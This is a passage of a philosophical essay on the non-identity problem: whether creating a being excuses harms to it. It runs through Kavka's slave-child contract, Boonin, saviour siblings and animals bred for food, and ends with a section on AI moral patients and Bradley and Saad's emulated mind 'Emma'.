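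A creator's attitude also matters in a more practical way. Suppose a doctor finds a cure for the painful condition when the child is five. Parents who wanted a child would be overjoyed, but the scientist would lose his subject. Someone who makes a being only for use has no reason of his own to protect it when its interests conflict with that use. We can object to giving such a person control over a child's future, even if he never treats the child differently than another creator would have. These are also the best grounds for Kavka's amended rule against treating the creation of a person merely as a means.

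If the scientist could never affect the child's treatment, and there could never be a cure, the only thing left to object to would be his vile wish for the child to be in pain. Bramble would conclude that the act is wrong, while someone who separates acts from motives would say only that the scientist is a bad man who did something another person could have done innocently.

### A child conceived for sale and then set free

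Suppose Kavka's couple sign the contract and conceive a child, but the legislature abolishes slavery the day before the birth. The contract lapses, a kind family adopts the boy, and he learns of the plan when he is 30.

On Woodward's account, nobody has violated the boy's right to freedom, so the couple have at most tried to wrong him. Hurley and Weinberg hold that we wrong someone by acting in ways we can reasonably expect to violate their claims, and by that standard the couple wronged him. Their comparison with negligence gives him a weaker claim, since a driver who speeds past a pedestrian without hitting them normally owes no damages. Kumar thinks that parents can wrong a child by exposing it to an avoidable risk even if no harm results, and a contract to sell the child surely creates such a risk. Chambers thinks that a timely change in the law doesn't excuse the couple, just as the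 well-off relative doesn't excuse the young woman. Bramble thinks the act was wrong because greed led to it, whatever happened afterwards.

A comparison with an older child supports the boy's complaint. If parents agreed to sell their six-year-old daughter, and the buyer died on his way to collect her, they would have betrayed her even if she did not find out for years. The boy's complaint is weaker because he had no trust in his parents for them to betray, but until the day before his birth they intended to hand him over. The organ donor whom the patients spare at the last moment is in a similar position, and either of them could reasonably expect an apology.

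If nobody frees the slave, his parents owe him far more than an apology. They made the same decision for the same reasons as in the case where someone frees him, so the way they decided cannot explain why they owe him so much more. We have to count his years as a slave, either as a continuing violation of his rights or as a harm his parents could have spared him.

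## Could it be that the couple do nothing wrong?

The accounts so far all begin with the judgment that Kavka's couple act wrongly and try to explain it. David Boonin, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks we should give up such judgments instead. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), he goes through the objections premise by premise and concludes that none succeeds.

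His main example is a woman called Wilma. Her doctor tells her that if she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she first takes a pill every day for two months, her child will be healthy. The pills have no side effects and her insurance pays for them. Wilma finds them a bit too inconvenient, throws them away and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, is blind and has a life worth living. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different, sighted child called Rocks.

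Boonin uses the argument from existence to show that Wilma wrongs nobody. He adds that an act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong, and concludes that Wilma does nothing wrong. He calls this the Implausible Conclusion. The philosopher Fiona Woollard states his general view this way: an act cannot be made wrong by its effects on future people whose lives are worth living and who would not exist without it. This view seems to apply to Kavka's couple as well as to Wilma.

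### Why accept an implausible conclusion?

Stephen Kershnar (2015), reviewing the book, lists three tests that Boonin applies to any objection. The objection must rest on something other than our dislike of the conclusion. It must still work against the weakest version of the premise that the argument needs. And its implications must not be even harder to believe than the conclusion.

Many objections fail the test about implications. Molly Gardner proposes that a condition harms someone if they would be better off existing without it, so Wilma harms Pebbles by causing her to be blind. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, replies with the example of Mort, a mortal man. If Mort would be better off living forever, then on Gardner's account his parents harmed him by conceiving him, and all other parents harmed their children in the same way. Boonin also imagines Betty, whose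 child will be blind no matter when she conceives. If Pebbles's blindness makes Wilma's act wrong, then Betty's act is wrong too, which Boonin finds much harder to believe than that Wilma did nothing wrong.

Other replies to the argument from existence have a similar problem. Benatar's view condemns most ordinary parents, and Kavka's idea of a restricted life counts against the enslaved couple. The best case for Boonin's position is that a principle strong enough to condemn creators who leave nobody worse off tends to condemn people who seem plainly innocent too. It may be more reasonable to give up a judgment about one strange case than to accept such a principle.

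However, the strength of this case depends on how implausible the conclusion is. It is not so hard to believe that Wilma does nothing wrong, but it is much harder to believe this of a couple who sell their child to buy a yacht. An objection with drawbacks too serious to accept in Wilma's case may therefore be worth accepting in theirs.

Boonin's reasons also fit the couple less well. He argues that Pebbles has no grounds for resentment, because Wilma gave her the best result she could. The slave's parents cannot tell him that, since they could have had him and kept him free. In *Why Wear Blinders?*, Roberts (2019) argues that even if Boonin's approach works when a creator has two options, it fails when there are three. Boonin disputes this, but Kavka's couple do seem to have a third option, which is to have the child and keep him free.

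Boonin even describes a wrong that resembles the couple's. Suppose a police officer is going to cause you $8,000 in damage but steals $5,000 from you instead. On Boonin's definition, the theft does not harm you, because you would otherwise have lost $3,000 more. But he says that the officer has no right to take the money, and that the definition allows for the theft to wrong you. The couple have no right to sell anyone either, and their only defence, like the officer's, is what they would otherwise have done.

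### An argument from pairs of choices

Boonin also offers some support for his conclusion that does not depend on refuting objections. Kershnar thinks the best of it is this argument.

1. If the only options are a blind child and no child, it is not wrong to conceive the blind child.
2. If the only options are no child and a sighted child, it is not wrong to have no child.
3. If it is not wrong to choose A over B when those are the only options, and not wrong to choose B over C when those are the only options, then it is not wrong to choose A over C when those are the only options.
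4. So if the only options are a blind child and a sighted child, it is not wrong to conceive the blind child.

The principle in step 3 fails, though it looks harmless, in McMahan's case of an agent who can create the same person with a longer or a shorter life. It seems permissible to create someone who will live to 60 rather than nobody, and to create nobody rather than someone who will live to 80. It does not follow that the agent may give a person 60 years when he could just as easily have given the same person 80.

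Boonin could restrict the principle to choices between different people. He would then need to explain why it holds in those cases, and the obvious explanation is that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been. But the argument from existence already relied on that thought, so the new argument would add little. It also does not help to defend Kavka's couple, because the counterpart of step 1 in their case is that conceiving a slave is permissible if the alternative is no child, which is the point in dispute.

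Gardner raises a different objection in her review of Boonin's book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*. She points out that an act can be permissible even though there is a moral reason against it. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, you may break the promise to save a drowning child. The promise still gave you a reason to go, which is why you might apologise afterwards, and why it would have been wrong to stay at home and shop online instead. She thinks there is likewise a reason against conceiving a blind child, even for someone who can have no other child, though the wish to be a parent may override it.

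On this view, Betty may have her child, and Wilma still has a reason to wait. The couple's yacht is much more like the online shopping than the drowning child. To show that the couple do nothing wrong, Boonin needs to claim that there is no reason against creating a slave, or only one so slight that a yacht outweighs it.

### Heyd's strict view

David Heyd reaches a similar position in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* (2009). He argues that things are good or bad only for someone, and that moral reasons about a person's good apply only if the person exists or is going to exist anyway. When a choice determines whether someone will exist, that person's interests therefore cannot count for or against it. Some philosophers give nonexistence a value of zero and compare a life with that. Heyd objects that nonexistence has no value to compare, not even zero, just as someone without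 a bank account has no balance.

So creators have no duty to the people they might create when choosing whom to create. Heyd thinks we can still judge creators by their character and by how their choice affects existing people. He compares two couples, each with a seriously ill child. One couple could only have had an ill child, while the other could have had a healthy one by waiting a year. Heyd concludes that our judgment is about the parents, because we sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second even though the two children suffer equally.

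The example doesn't settle the matter, because Parfit's same-number principle explains it equally well. The second couple could have brought about a better outcome with the same number of people, and the first could not. Another of Heyd's examples is more persuasive. We might advise a 14-year-old girl who wants a baby to wait a few years. It would be absurd to advise her to let a more mature woman have a baby instead, although the baby she would have had now never exists in either case. That advice is absurd because it ignores the girl's own interest in being a mother. This shows that we care about more than how well off the resulting child would be, but it doesn't show that we care only about existing people.

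Heyd holds that creating a miserable child does not wrong it, but he accepts Roberts's point that Kavka's couple could have had the same child without selling it. He can therefore still condemn the sale.

Heyd's extension of the non-identity problem from birth to upbringing threatens this verdict, though. He says he cannot sensibly complain that his parents raised him as a secular Israeli Jew and not as an English Anglican priest, because his upbringing helped to form the values by which he judges his life. A slaveholder might similarly argue that a man raised as a slave from birth would have been a different sort of person if he had grown up free, so perhaps the slave cannot say that freedom would have been better for him. But Heyd allows us to criticise a life by appealing to features a person would have whatever their upbringing. A dislike of being beaten or locked up is surely one of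 these, so the slave can make this complaint.

### What drives the verdict on the slave child?

Heyd also doubts how far we can trust intuitions about creating people, because there are few good analogies for it, the problem is historically new, and the philosophers who report their intuitions usually have a theory to defend. Wasserman (2019), in *Chasing the Elusive Wrongdoing Intuition*, thinks Wilma may seem to act wrongly because we know little about her reasons except that she found the pills a bit too inconvenient. He points out that nobody minds when some couples time a pregnancy to avoid spending its last months in summer heat, even though they know this affects which child they have.

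Kavka's case supplies many more reasons for disapproval, and we can remove them one at a time.

The couple's greed is the easiest feature of the case to remove, since a couple who signed out of kindness would still act wrongly. Greed does make Kavka's couple harder to excuse than Wilma. Boonin defends her against the charge of bad character by saying we have no reason to think she would make the same choice if it harmed Pebbles. Kavka's couple hand over a child who already exists and could be free, so this defense does not apply to them.

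We may also doubt that a slave's life is worth living, whatever Kavka stipulates. Suppose the contract gives the wealthy man only two years of the child's unpaid labour, from 18 to 20, and the child is free before and after. Hardly anyone would doubt that this life is worth living. Signing this contract seems less terrible, but still wrong.

The couple's support for an unjust institution explains little of the objection to what they do. Suppose the wealthy man is the last slaveholder in the country, slavery will end by law when he dies, and nobody else ever learns of the contract. The couple then don't encourage a trade in slaves or make anyone else's slavery last longer, but their choice is hardly any better. Kershnar considers a similar explanation of what is wrong with Wilma's choice, that educating a blind child might cost taxpayers an extra $650,000. He accepts that most people would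 still object if Wilma were rich enough to pay for everything herself.

Removing the slaveholder's wrong makes much more difference. Suppose both parents carry an incurable condition that would confine any child of theirs to a germ-free house. The wealthy man, who is lonely, owns such a house and pays the couple $50,000 to have a child who will live there with him. The child will have good care and a life worth living, but no more freedom of movement than many slaves. Nobody owns the child, and the wealthy man would gladly let him leave if it were safe. The couple still buy their yacht. We naturally feel uneasy about their motive and about creating such a confined life, but most of the outrage is gone.

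We can also keep the slaveholder and remove the couple's part in what he does. Suppose they want a child to love, and know that the wealthy man will seize any child they have. He pays them nothing and they cannot stop him. They are now in a position close to that of the enslaved couple, whose child has a complaint against the owner but not against them. Having the child might be unwise or even reckless, but it is not outrageous in the way that selling the child is.

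The verdict on Kavka's couple therefore seems to depend mainly on their delivering a child to someone who will wrong him. Removing features of the case one at a time can mislead, because some may matter only in combination. Greed, for instance, may matter more when it leads someone to sell a child than when it leads someone to have one. Still, we can be about as confident that it would be wrong for the couple to hand over their baby as that it would be wrong for them to sell a six-year-old. We should be less confident that they would do wrong merely by conceiving a child whose life was equally restricted. Someone could accept Boonin's conclusion about both Wilma and the child in the germ-free house and still condemn the slave contract.

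### Surveys of the public

In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public about choices that affect who will exist. They advertised the survey on the website of *Aeon*, a magazine of ideas, for two weeks in January 2017. Of the 1,313 people who started, 763 finished. Half of these had a graduate degree, 47% had studied philosophy at university, and 20% had already read about the non-identity problem.

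The main question concerned Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes that can cause severe brain damage in a fetus if a pregnant woman catches it. Mosquito control protects children who will exist anyway, while contraception lets women delay pregnancy until the risk is lower, so different children are born. Participants said on a seven-point scale which of the two they would rather fund, and could explain why. The researchers then explained the non-identity problem and repeated the questions. Later questions covered Parfit's 14-year-old girl, his choice between conserving and depleting resources, and a couple choosing between two embryos.

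Most participants preferred mosquito control, but 66% of that group said non-identity had not influenced them, as did 95% of those who preferred contraception. Participants were divided over one of the thought experiments. In another, most said that lowering future people's quality of life would be wrong, harmful and blameworthy, although no particular person would be worse off. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017), in *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, reported an earlier survey of 93 Americans that also found a preference for mosquito control and little sign that non-identity explained it.

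The word "harmful" matters for step 3 of the argument from existence, where only comparative harm counts as harm. The researchers suggest that participants either misunderstood the problem or had a different idea of harm. If they had a different idea of harm, step 3 is less widely accepted than Boonin needs it to be. If they misunderstood, which is possible even though they had just read the explanation, their answers are little evidence about step 3.

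The sample was also self-selected and unusually well educated, and people sometimes misjudge what influenced them. More importantly, none of the questions involved someone who creates a child in order to sell or kill it. Participants might disapprove of depleting resources because they care how well future people live in general, and that concern is a poor guide to a case where the alternative is that one fewer person exists. To test Kavka's case better, researchers could describe the slave contract to some participants and the germ-free house to others, then ask each group, as separate questions, whether the couple may conceive the child and whether they may hand him over.

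## When may a created being bear a cost for the sake of others?

Kavka's couple will only go without a yacht if they refuse the contract, while the patients will die if they leave the organ donor alone. To see how much this difference matters, suppose the couple already have a daughter who will die without a $50,000 operation, and they have no other way to pay for it. We would judge them much less harshly, because they would be acting out of desperation rather than greed. But they would still have no more right to sell the baby than to sell a six-year-old son.

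Smaller costs are different. Few people would object if parents let a nurse take a teaspoon of a baby's blood to save his sister.

### The usual limits

The table gives roughly what most people would accept when nobody created the person for a purpose.

| What others take | An adult agrees | An adult refuses | The person is a baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blood sample | Permissible, even for a trivial purpose | Wrong for a trivial purpose, disputed if a life is at stake | Permissible to save a life, if the parents agree |
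| A kidney | Permissible to save a life | Wrong, even to save a life | Wrong, even to save a life |
| A life | Disputed, even to save five people | Wrong, even to save five people | Wrong, even to save five people |

The benefit to others matters most when the harm is small. It is wrong to prick a stranger's finger for fun, but at least arguably permissible to do it to save someone's life. As the harm grows, the benefit matters less and consent matters more. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for organs, and nearly everyone agrees that he may not.

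McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, imagines a society that keeps its population steady by letting people have a child only when someone dies. Because organs are scarce, it allows some extra births on condition that doctors painlessly kill these extra people at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. An extra person who would otherwise have lived to eighty loses thirty years, while five recipients might gain fifty years each, or 250 in all. McMahan still thinks the policy is clearly wrong. He holds that the extra people, once they are persons, have a right not to be killed, and that it is irrelevant that they owe their existence to the policy.

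The rules are different for people who cannot consent. The *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), a European treaty, allows a medical intervention on such a person only for that person's direct benefit, with some exceptions. One exception covers tissue that grows back, such as bone marrow. According to a 2003 reservation by Croatia, reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, doctors may take this tissue only if no compatible donor who can consent is available, and only for the donor's brother or sister. Croatia used the reservation to opt out of these limits. A kidney does not grow back, so the exception does not cover it.

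Parents can volunteer a child for a sacrifice that nobody could force on an adult. The legal scholar Michele Goodwin (2007), in *My Sister's Keeper?*, finds this troubling. American common law traditionally does not let one person impose a duty to rescue on another, yet she notes many cases in which children have supplied blood, marrow, skin and even organs to relatives. The best defence is that someone has to decide for a baby, and a baby has made no decision for others to override. But the baby hasn't agreed either, so this defence works only if the sacrifice is small.

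Many philosophers who believe in rights also think that a large enough gain can override them, a view called threshold deontology. If killing one man were the only way to stop a plague that would kill a million people, few would insist on his right to live. But any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If it is permissible to kill one person to save a thousand, it is hard to say why it should be wrong to kill one to save 999. Still, hardly anyone puts the threshold as low as five, because that would permit the surgeon to kill his visitor to save five patients.

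Even if killing the donor were permissible once enough lives were at stake, that would not support the patients' appeal to his origins. A plague that justified killing him would equally justify killing the sister he grew up with, if her death would also stop it.

### Does having made the being change the limits?

The idea that a being owes its creator its life could not justify killing the organ donor, but it is more plausible as a justification for imposing small burdens. Suppose that a sick girl needs bone marrow and that two small children match her. One is a neighbour's son, and the other is a boy whose parents conceived him so that he could donate. Donating would leave either boy sore for a few days. The second boy is alive because of the plan for him to donate, whereas the neighbour's son has gained nothing from it. It therefore seems fairer to ask the second boy, much as it is fair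 to charge a bridge toll to the people who cross.

But drivers can choose another road, and the boy never chose to be conceived. The argument also applies too widely, because all children received their lives from their parents. A couple who conceived a child out of love gave him just as much as a couple who conceived him for his marrow, and it would be odd if only the second couple could ask for something in return. At most, the boy's origin might break a tie if it were permissible to take marrow from either child.

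Family life gives a better reason for looser limits, but only for those who bring up the child. Parents may move house to be near a sick daughter's hospital, even though her brother will lose his friends. Families could hardly function if no child ever had to give anything up for another. Adoptive parents may make the same decision, so this freedom doesn't depend on having created the child. Kavka's couple do not bring up their child, and neither do the patients who arrange the donor's conception.

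Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating someone tightens the limits on the costs one may impose on them. This reverses the objection from existential debt. On their view, whoever intentionally creates a being with a humanlike mind becomes responsible for its welfare, and must support it or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. The usual argument for such duties is that parents create a child who depends on care, so they must provide that care or find someone who will.

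Schwitzgebel and Garza add that creators are responsible for what their creations are like. Parents have little control over a child's temperament, but the designer of an artificial mind might be able to set its ordinary level of happiness. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the designer to a parent, an employer or a god, and think an employer's duties are usually weaker than what the designer owes. They also think that someone who buys and launches such a being, or adopts it from a previous caretaker, takes on similar duties.

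These are mainly duties to help, whereas the table lists limits on harming. At 20, the donor already has as strong a right to live as anyone, and it is hard to see how a duty of care could make it stronger. The duty does affect how much his creators must give up for him. If he needed an expensive operation, they might have to spend their savings on it even if strangers would not have to.

A duty of care also restricts what creators may give away on a child's behalf. A trustee may not donate a child's inheritance to a hospital, even though the child would be generous to donate it at 30. Similarly, parents have less freedom to give up their baby's marrow than he will have when he is grown. This counts against taking more from a created being than we could take from someone else in its position.

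The duties can also conflict. Parents who conceive one child to save another have created both and must look after both. If they refuse to let the healthy child donate, they could fail the sick one. The patients cannot appeal to such a conflict, since they want to save themselves.

### Saviour siblings

A saviour sibling is a child whom parents conceive so that the child's tissue can save a brother or sister. Patients with certain blood diseases need a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor with matching tissue markers, called HLA. According to Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Are Saviour Siblings a Special Case in Procreative Ethics?*, the chance of being an acceptable match is about 0.25% for an unrelated American and 25% for a sibling. Clinics can improve the odds by creating several embryos, testing them and implanting one that matches. If the disease is recessive, three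 in four embryos do not have it and one in four matches, so 3/16 (3/4 × 1/4) are both healthy and suitable.

Jack and Lisa Nash of Colorado became famous in 2000 for having a child who could donate stem cells to their daughter Molly. She had Fanconi anaemia, which almost always leads to leukaemia by the age of ten. After several rounds of in-vitro fertilisation, they had an embryo that was free of the disease and a tissue match for Molly. Their son Adam was born that summer, and within weeks doctors at the University of Minnesota gave Molly stem cells from his umbilical cord. CBS News reported that the treatment gave her an 85% chance of beating the disease.

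The Star Tribune's *'Savior sibling' raises a decade of life-and-death questions* (2010) reports that the doctors had used a few teaspoons of cord blood, which Lisa Nash said would otherwise have gone in the trash. Molly was alive at 16, when she returned for her ten-year check-up, and found her little brother irritating. Adam, whom the *New York Post* had called "Little Frankenstein", grew up healthy and helped disabled children to ski, according to the Star Tribune's *'Little Frankenstein,' conceived so Minnesota doctors could save sister*.

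Taking cord blood after a birth does the baby no physical harm, so Adam bore no real cost, and his case hardly tests how much a created being may bear for others. Critics objected that his parents had selected him for a trait useful to someone else. Lisa Nash told Newsday that they had him "first and foremost because we wanted a bigger family", and that they would have screened their embryos for the disease anyway. That makes the Nashes quite unlike Kavka's couple, who would have had no child without the contract.

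But many donor children give more than cord blood. Kakourou, Kahraman and colleagues (2018), in *The clinical utility of PGD with HLA matching*, collected records from 14 centres, where 364 couples had 136 babies through embryo matching. The centres reported 57 transplants, 37 of which (64.9%) combined cord blood with bone marrow from the donor child. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns treat cord blood as the typical donation and marrow as something the child may have to give later. These figures suggest that marrow donation is common, although the centres reported no transplant for most of the babies, and the missing cases might differ.

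The transplants often work. *Preimplantation genetic testing with HLA matching* (2020) reports that 25 of 26 transplants at a Brussels centre succeeded. Having a matched child is harder. The 162 couples treated in Brussels had 60 matched children, and the 17 couples described in *Effectiveness of preimplantation genetic testing in sickle cell disease* had three.

The philosopher Claudia Mills doubts that it is acceptable to create a child as a donor, though she accepts many other self-interested reasons for having children. She thinks the benefits of a good relationship should go both ways and come from the relationship itself. For example, a dinner invitation is a compliment if your friend invites you because she enjoys your jokes, but not if she wants lifts to work, which anyone with a car could give her. Parents who want a playmate for their daughter can meet both conditions, but parents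 who want a tissue match seem to want a one-way benefit that any suitable donor could supply.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns answer that the donor child also gains loving parents and a sister. Parents who go through fertility treatment and a pregnancy to save one child are unlikely to be callous towards the next. They add that parents often have a second child partly as company for the first, and nobody calls this exploitation. If parents may have a child for companionship, it would be strange to forbid them to have one to save a life.

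This is a good defence of conceiving the child, but it doesn't settle what his parents may take from him. On that question, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns appeal to the conditions that the American Academy of Pediatrics sets for any child who donates marrow. There must be no adult match available, the donor and recipient must be close, and the recipient must have some chance of benefiting. The risks to the donor must be small and reasonable, and the parents must consent, as must the donor in some cases. These conditions are the same whether the parents conceived the child for love or for his marrow, so on this approach, creating him doesn't change what they may take.

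The psychological harms are less certain. Goodwin cites research by Wendy Packman and Mary Crittenden in which children who gave marrow to a sibling often suffered anxiety and seemed to feel worse about themselves than siblings who had not donated. The research covers sibling donors in general, so it gives no special reason to worry about children conceived to donate. But a child conceived for that purpose is much more likely to become a donor, and his parents must decide for him while their other child may be dying, so an independent adviser for the donor seems sensible.

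Consent becomes harder to judge if the sister needs a kidney when her brother is 18. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that he can agree freely even though refusing would be terrible, just as a crash victim can freely agree to an amputation that will save her life. The comparison is imperfect because the crash victim gives up her leg for her own sake, not someone else's. Still, adults do give kidneys to their siblings, and we usually admire them for it. But his parents would wrong him if they told him that his purpose was to be a donor.

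In Britain, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* allows the regulator to license clinics to match embryos to a seriously ill sibling who needs cord blood, marrow or other tissue, but not to one who needs a whole organ. Parents therefore cannot use the technique to create a kidney donor, even if they plan to wait until he is old enough to agree. This seems a reasonable precaution, since he would grow up knowing that everyone hoped he would say yes.

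### Animals bred for food

The created beings discussed so far are persons, or children who will become persons. McMahan also asks whether people may do to animals what they may not do to the organ donor. He uses the term "benign carnivorism" for giving animals good lives and then killing them painlessly for food. But people in rich countries mostly eat animals from factory farms, where the animals suffer more or less continuously, as McMahan (2019) points out in *Eating meat*. These animals' lives are probably not worth living, so the argument from existence fails at its first step.

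Animals raised for benign carnivorism have good lives and would never have existed without the practice, but McMahan does not think they have the rights that protect the donor. Suppose surgeons could save two five-year-old children by painlessly killing a chimpanzee and using its organs. Most people would allow this, though virtually nobody would allow the surgeons to kill one five-year-old to save two others.

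We might say instead that the chimpanzee has a weaker right, which can be overridden to save a child's life but not to provide a meal. McMahan objects that if the strength of a right varied with the interest it protected, the right would add almost nothing to the interest. This objection seems hasty. If a person's right gives way only when very many lives are at stake, an animal's right could give way when fewer are at stake and still protect the animal from being sacrificed for smaller benefits.

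McMahan argues against benign carnivorism without relying on animal rights, by comparing the interests at stake. One animal might provide a meal each for twenty people. Their only interest in eating it is the extra pleasure it gives them over a good meal of plants, and they taste the meat for just a few minutes. If each gets ten minutes of slightly greater pleasure, the total is 200 minutes. If the animal lived another three years and enjoyed eating for an hour a day, it would get nearly 1,100 hours of pleasure from eating alone. McMahan thinks its interest in living outweighs the diners' interest in eating it, even after a heavy discount for its weak psychological connections to its own future.

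A farmer might agree and then ask what to do with his herd. If he doesn't have to feed the animals for life, he could release them, but domesticated animals would suffer and die in the wild. Killing them would be kinder, and he might as well then sell the meat. McMahan replies that someone who creates a vulnerable and dependent animal arguably takes on duties of care, so the farmer must either arrange for the care it will need or not breed it. This applies the parental argument to a creature that will never be a person.

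McMahan objects to the killing, so he allows that it might be permissible to breed animals that die naturally, in good health, when their meat tastes best. Yet it seems wrong to create people who will die at fifty with healthy organs, even if doctors used the organs only with the donors' consent. He admits that he cannot fully explain why. People have no right to the possibility of living past fifty, since a couple may have a child even if any child of theirs would inherit that limit. Deliberately creating some people with shorter lives than others is unequal, but McMahan doubts that this inequality is objectionable enough to explain the wrong, because it is bad for none of them. He grants that the human case casts some doubt on whether breeding the animals is permissible.

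The chimpanzee case leads to a more serious difficulty. Some humans with severe cognitive impairments have mental capacities similar to a chimpanzee's. If rights depend on self-consciousness, autonomy and rationality, as McMahan suggests, these humans lack rights too, and it would seem permissible to kill one of them for organs that would save two children. Defenders of benign carnivorism are in a worse position, because if it is permissible to breed animals, give them good lives and kill them for a slightly tastier dinner, the same reasoning would permit similar use of humans with similar capacities. McMahan's comparison of interests rules out killing these humans for such small gains, but not for large ones.

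McMahan cannot reply by appealing to the fact that these humans belong to our species. In *Animal Ethics* (McMahan, 2000), he suggests that the best test of species membership may be a being's genome, which in practice means having human parents. It is hard to see why ancestry alone should determine whether surgeons may kill someone. One could protect both the impaired human and the chimpanzee, but would then have to give up the judgement that surgeons may use the chimpanzee to save two children.

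Engel, in *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, quotes an opponent who argues instead that we feel a special obligation to disabled members of our own species because they cannot survive without our care, and that we identify with them more closely than with a monkey. Identification is a poor basis for protection, since people have often identified most closely with their own race. The need for care is a better basis, but a calf on a farm cannot survive without care either. The farmer who bred the calf is responsible for that need, so he too has a special obligation to the animal he plans to kill.

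## Does "it would not exist otherwise" excuse costs imposed on AI systems?

A farmer can wrong a calf he breeds because the calf can suffer. Nobody knows whether a company can wrong an AI system it builds. The argument that they would not exist otherwise matters only for AI systems that are, or may be, moral patients, because a company needs no excuse for how it treats other systems.

### Which systems could have a complaint?

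Most of the dispute is about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe a wide split among experts. Some hold that any system performing the right computations is conscious, whatever its material. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers estimated at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade. Others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think only living things can be conscious. Butlin and Lappas saw little reason in early 2025 to think any existing system was conscious, but argue that developers must not ignore the possibility.

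MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% by 2050. It also reports that some American states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI systems, though such a ban can't determine whether a system suffers.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that moral standing need not depend on sentience. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as free and equal citizens because they have a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. They think neither capacity requires feelings, so a system that feels nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them by accident, but developers may soon be able to build them in.

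The argument from existence is hard to apply to an AI system that is a person but has no feelings, because the argument's first step is that the being has a life worth living. Such a system would have no pleasures to weigh against the costs. Its life could be good for it only in some other way, perhaps because its projects succeeded. Some philosophers think that a being can be well or badly off without being conscious. If they are wrong, the system would have claims on its developer but no wellbeing, so the developer could not answer those claims by saying that the system has a good life.

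### Why might it be wrong to create Emma?

Bradley and Saad avoid most of these doubts with their example of Emma, an emulation of a human brain. By the time the company releases her, her mental abilities match or exceed a normal adult's, and there is good evidence that she is conscious. They list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her while trying to make her safe and useful, the first of which is creating her.

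Bradley and Saad give six grounds for calling her creation wrongful:

- The company wants Emma for what she can do, and has no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her own sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her, and that the harms will not be primarily for her benefit.
- Her training takes many millennia of mental activity, so the harms dwarf those in an ordinary human life.
- To get one Emma who is fit for release, the company may have to create and destroy many others.
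- Having a child is an important part of a good life for many people, but a company has no life for Emma to improve.
- The company can hardly appeal to a freedom to procreate, because it admits that Emma will be dangerous and plans to restrict her own freedom to reproduce.

None of this is true of a typical couple, so one can condemn the company without agreeing with Benatar that people should stop having children.

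Some of these grounds identify a complaint that Emma could make, while others only remove an excuse for the company. The enslaved couple's wish for a family was a weighty reason to have a child. A company cannot have such a wish, but its employees and customers have lives, and in the story the company hopes that emulations will help people live much longer. That is a far better reason for creating someone than wanting a yacht. So the case against creating Emma depends heavily on what the company will do to her.

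The company can fall back on the argument that Emma would not exist otherwise, and her designers could strengthen it by giving her large amounts of pleasure to make up for the harms. Schwitzgebel discussed this strategy in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?* (2023).

### Can pleasure make up for the harm?

Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay to offset an AI system's suffering with pleasure. They compare offsetting to free-range meat. A farmer could give every cow a happy life before a painless death, but many people prefer cheaper meat, so most cows suffer without compensation. Bradley and Saad expect the market for AI systems to work the same way.

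They may be too pessimistic about the price. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) suggests that engineers could design minds to enjoy much longer and more intense pleasures than humans can, and a year of such pleasure might cost far less than a pasture. But a customer can visit a farm to see whether the cows are outdoors, while checking whether a computer is enjoying itself is much harder. Bradley and Saad point out that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering. Making Emma seem happy might cost the company less than actually making her happy.

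None of this explains what would be wrong with a company that did offer compensation. Bradley and Saad next reply that offsetting a wrong does not erase it, just as helping a colleague get a pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. They say that if the company has tormented and deluded Emma, letting her play the video game StarCraft II for a few virtual years hardly undoes it.

The company could object that the colleague already existed and could have had the pay rise without the punch, whereas Emma could not have existed without the suffering. But if her designers can give her ten happy years after tormenting her, they could give her the same ten years without the torment. Those years therefore do not excuse it, just as the happy holidays do not excuse the beatings.

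A better answer for the company is that safety required the suffering. Kavka's couple could have kept their child without endangering anyone, but an untested Emma might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that any child of a certain couple would carry an infection that is deadly to others, never fall ill from it, and have to live in quarantine. Once the child exists, the danger to the neighbours justifies the quarantine. If the couple want a child to love, and make its confined life as good as they can, they can truthfully tell it that no better life was possible for it. A company that treated Emma in this spirit would have a respectable version of the argument from existence.

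However, such a company would have to show that safety required each sacrifice. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company often resets Emma to an earlier, rested state because running her while she slept would be expensive. This saves money without protecting anyone, so the company has no better excuse than the couple with the yacht.

Bradley and Saad's remaining reply is that benefits to one individual cannot compensate another for a harm. A man who robs you cannot make up for it by giving a generous present to a stranger. The company makes many Emmas, and those it deletes early get nothing from the pleasures of those it releases.

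Suppose the company makes 1,000 early versions, each with a life worth −5 (worse than nothing), and one finished Emma with a life worth 10,000. The total is 1,000 × (−5) + 10,000 = 5,000, so the project has created twice as much good as bad. Yet 1,000 of the 1,001 individuals would have been better off uncreated, and step 1 of the argument from existence is false of each of them.

A utilitarian might still approve of the project because total welfare is so high, but he would be claiming that the finished Emma's happiness is worth the others' suffering. That is a different defence from the argument from existence, which was supposed to show that the company wronged nobody.

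### Costs built in and costs chosen later

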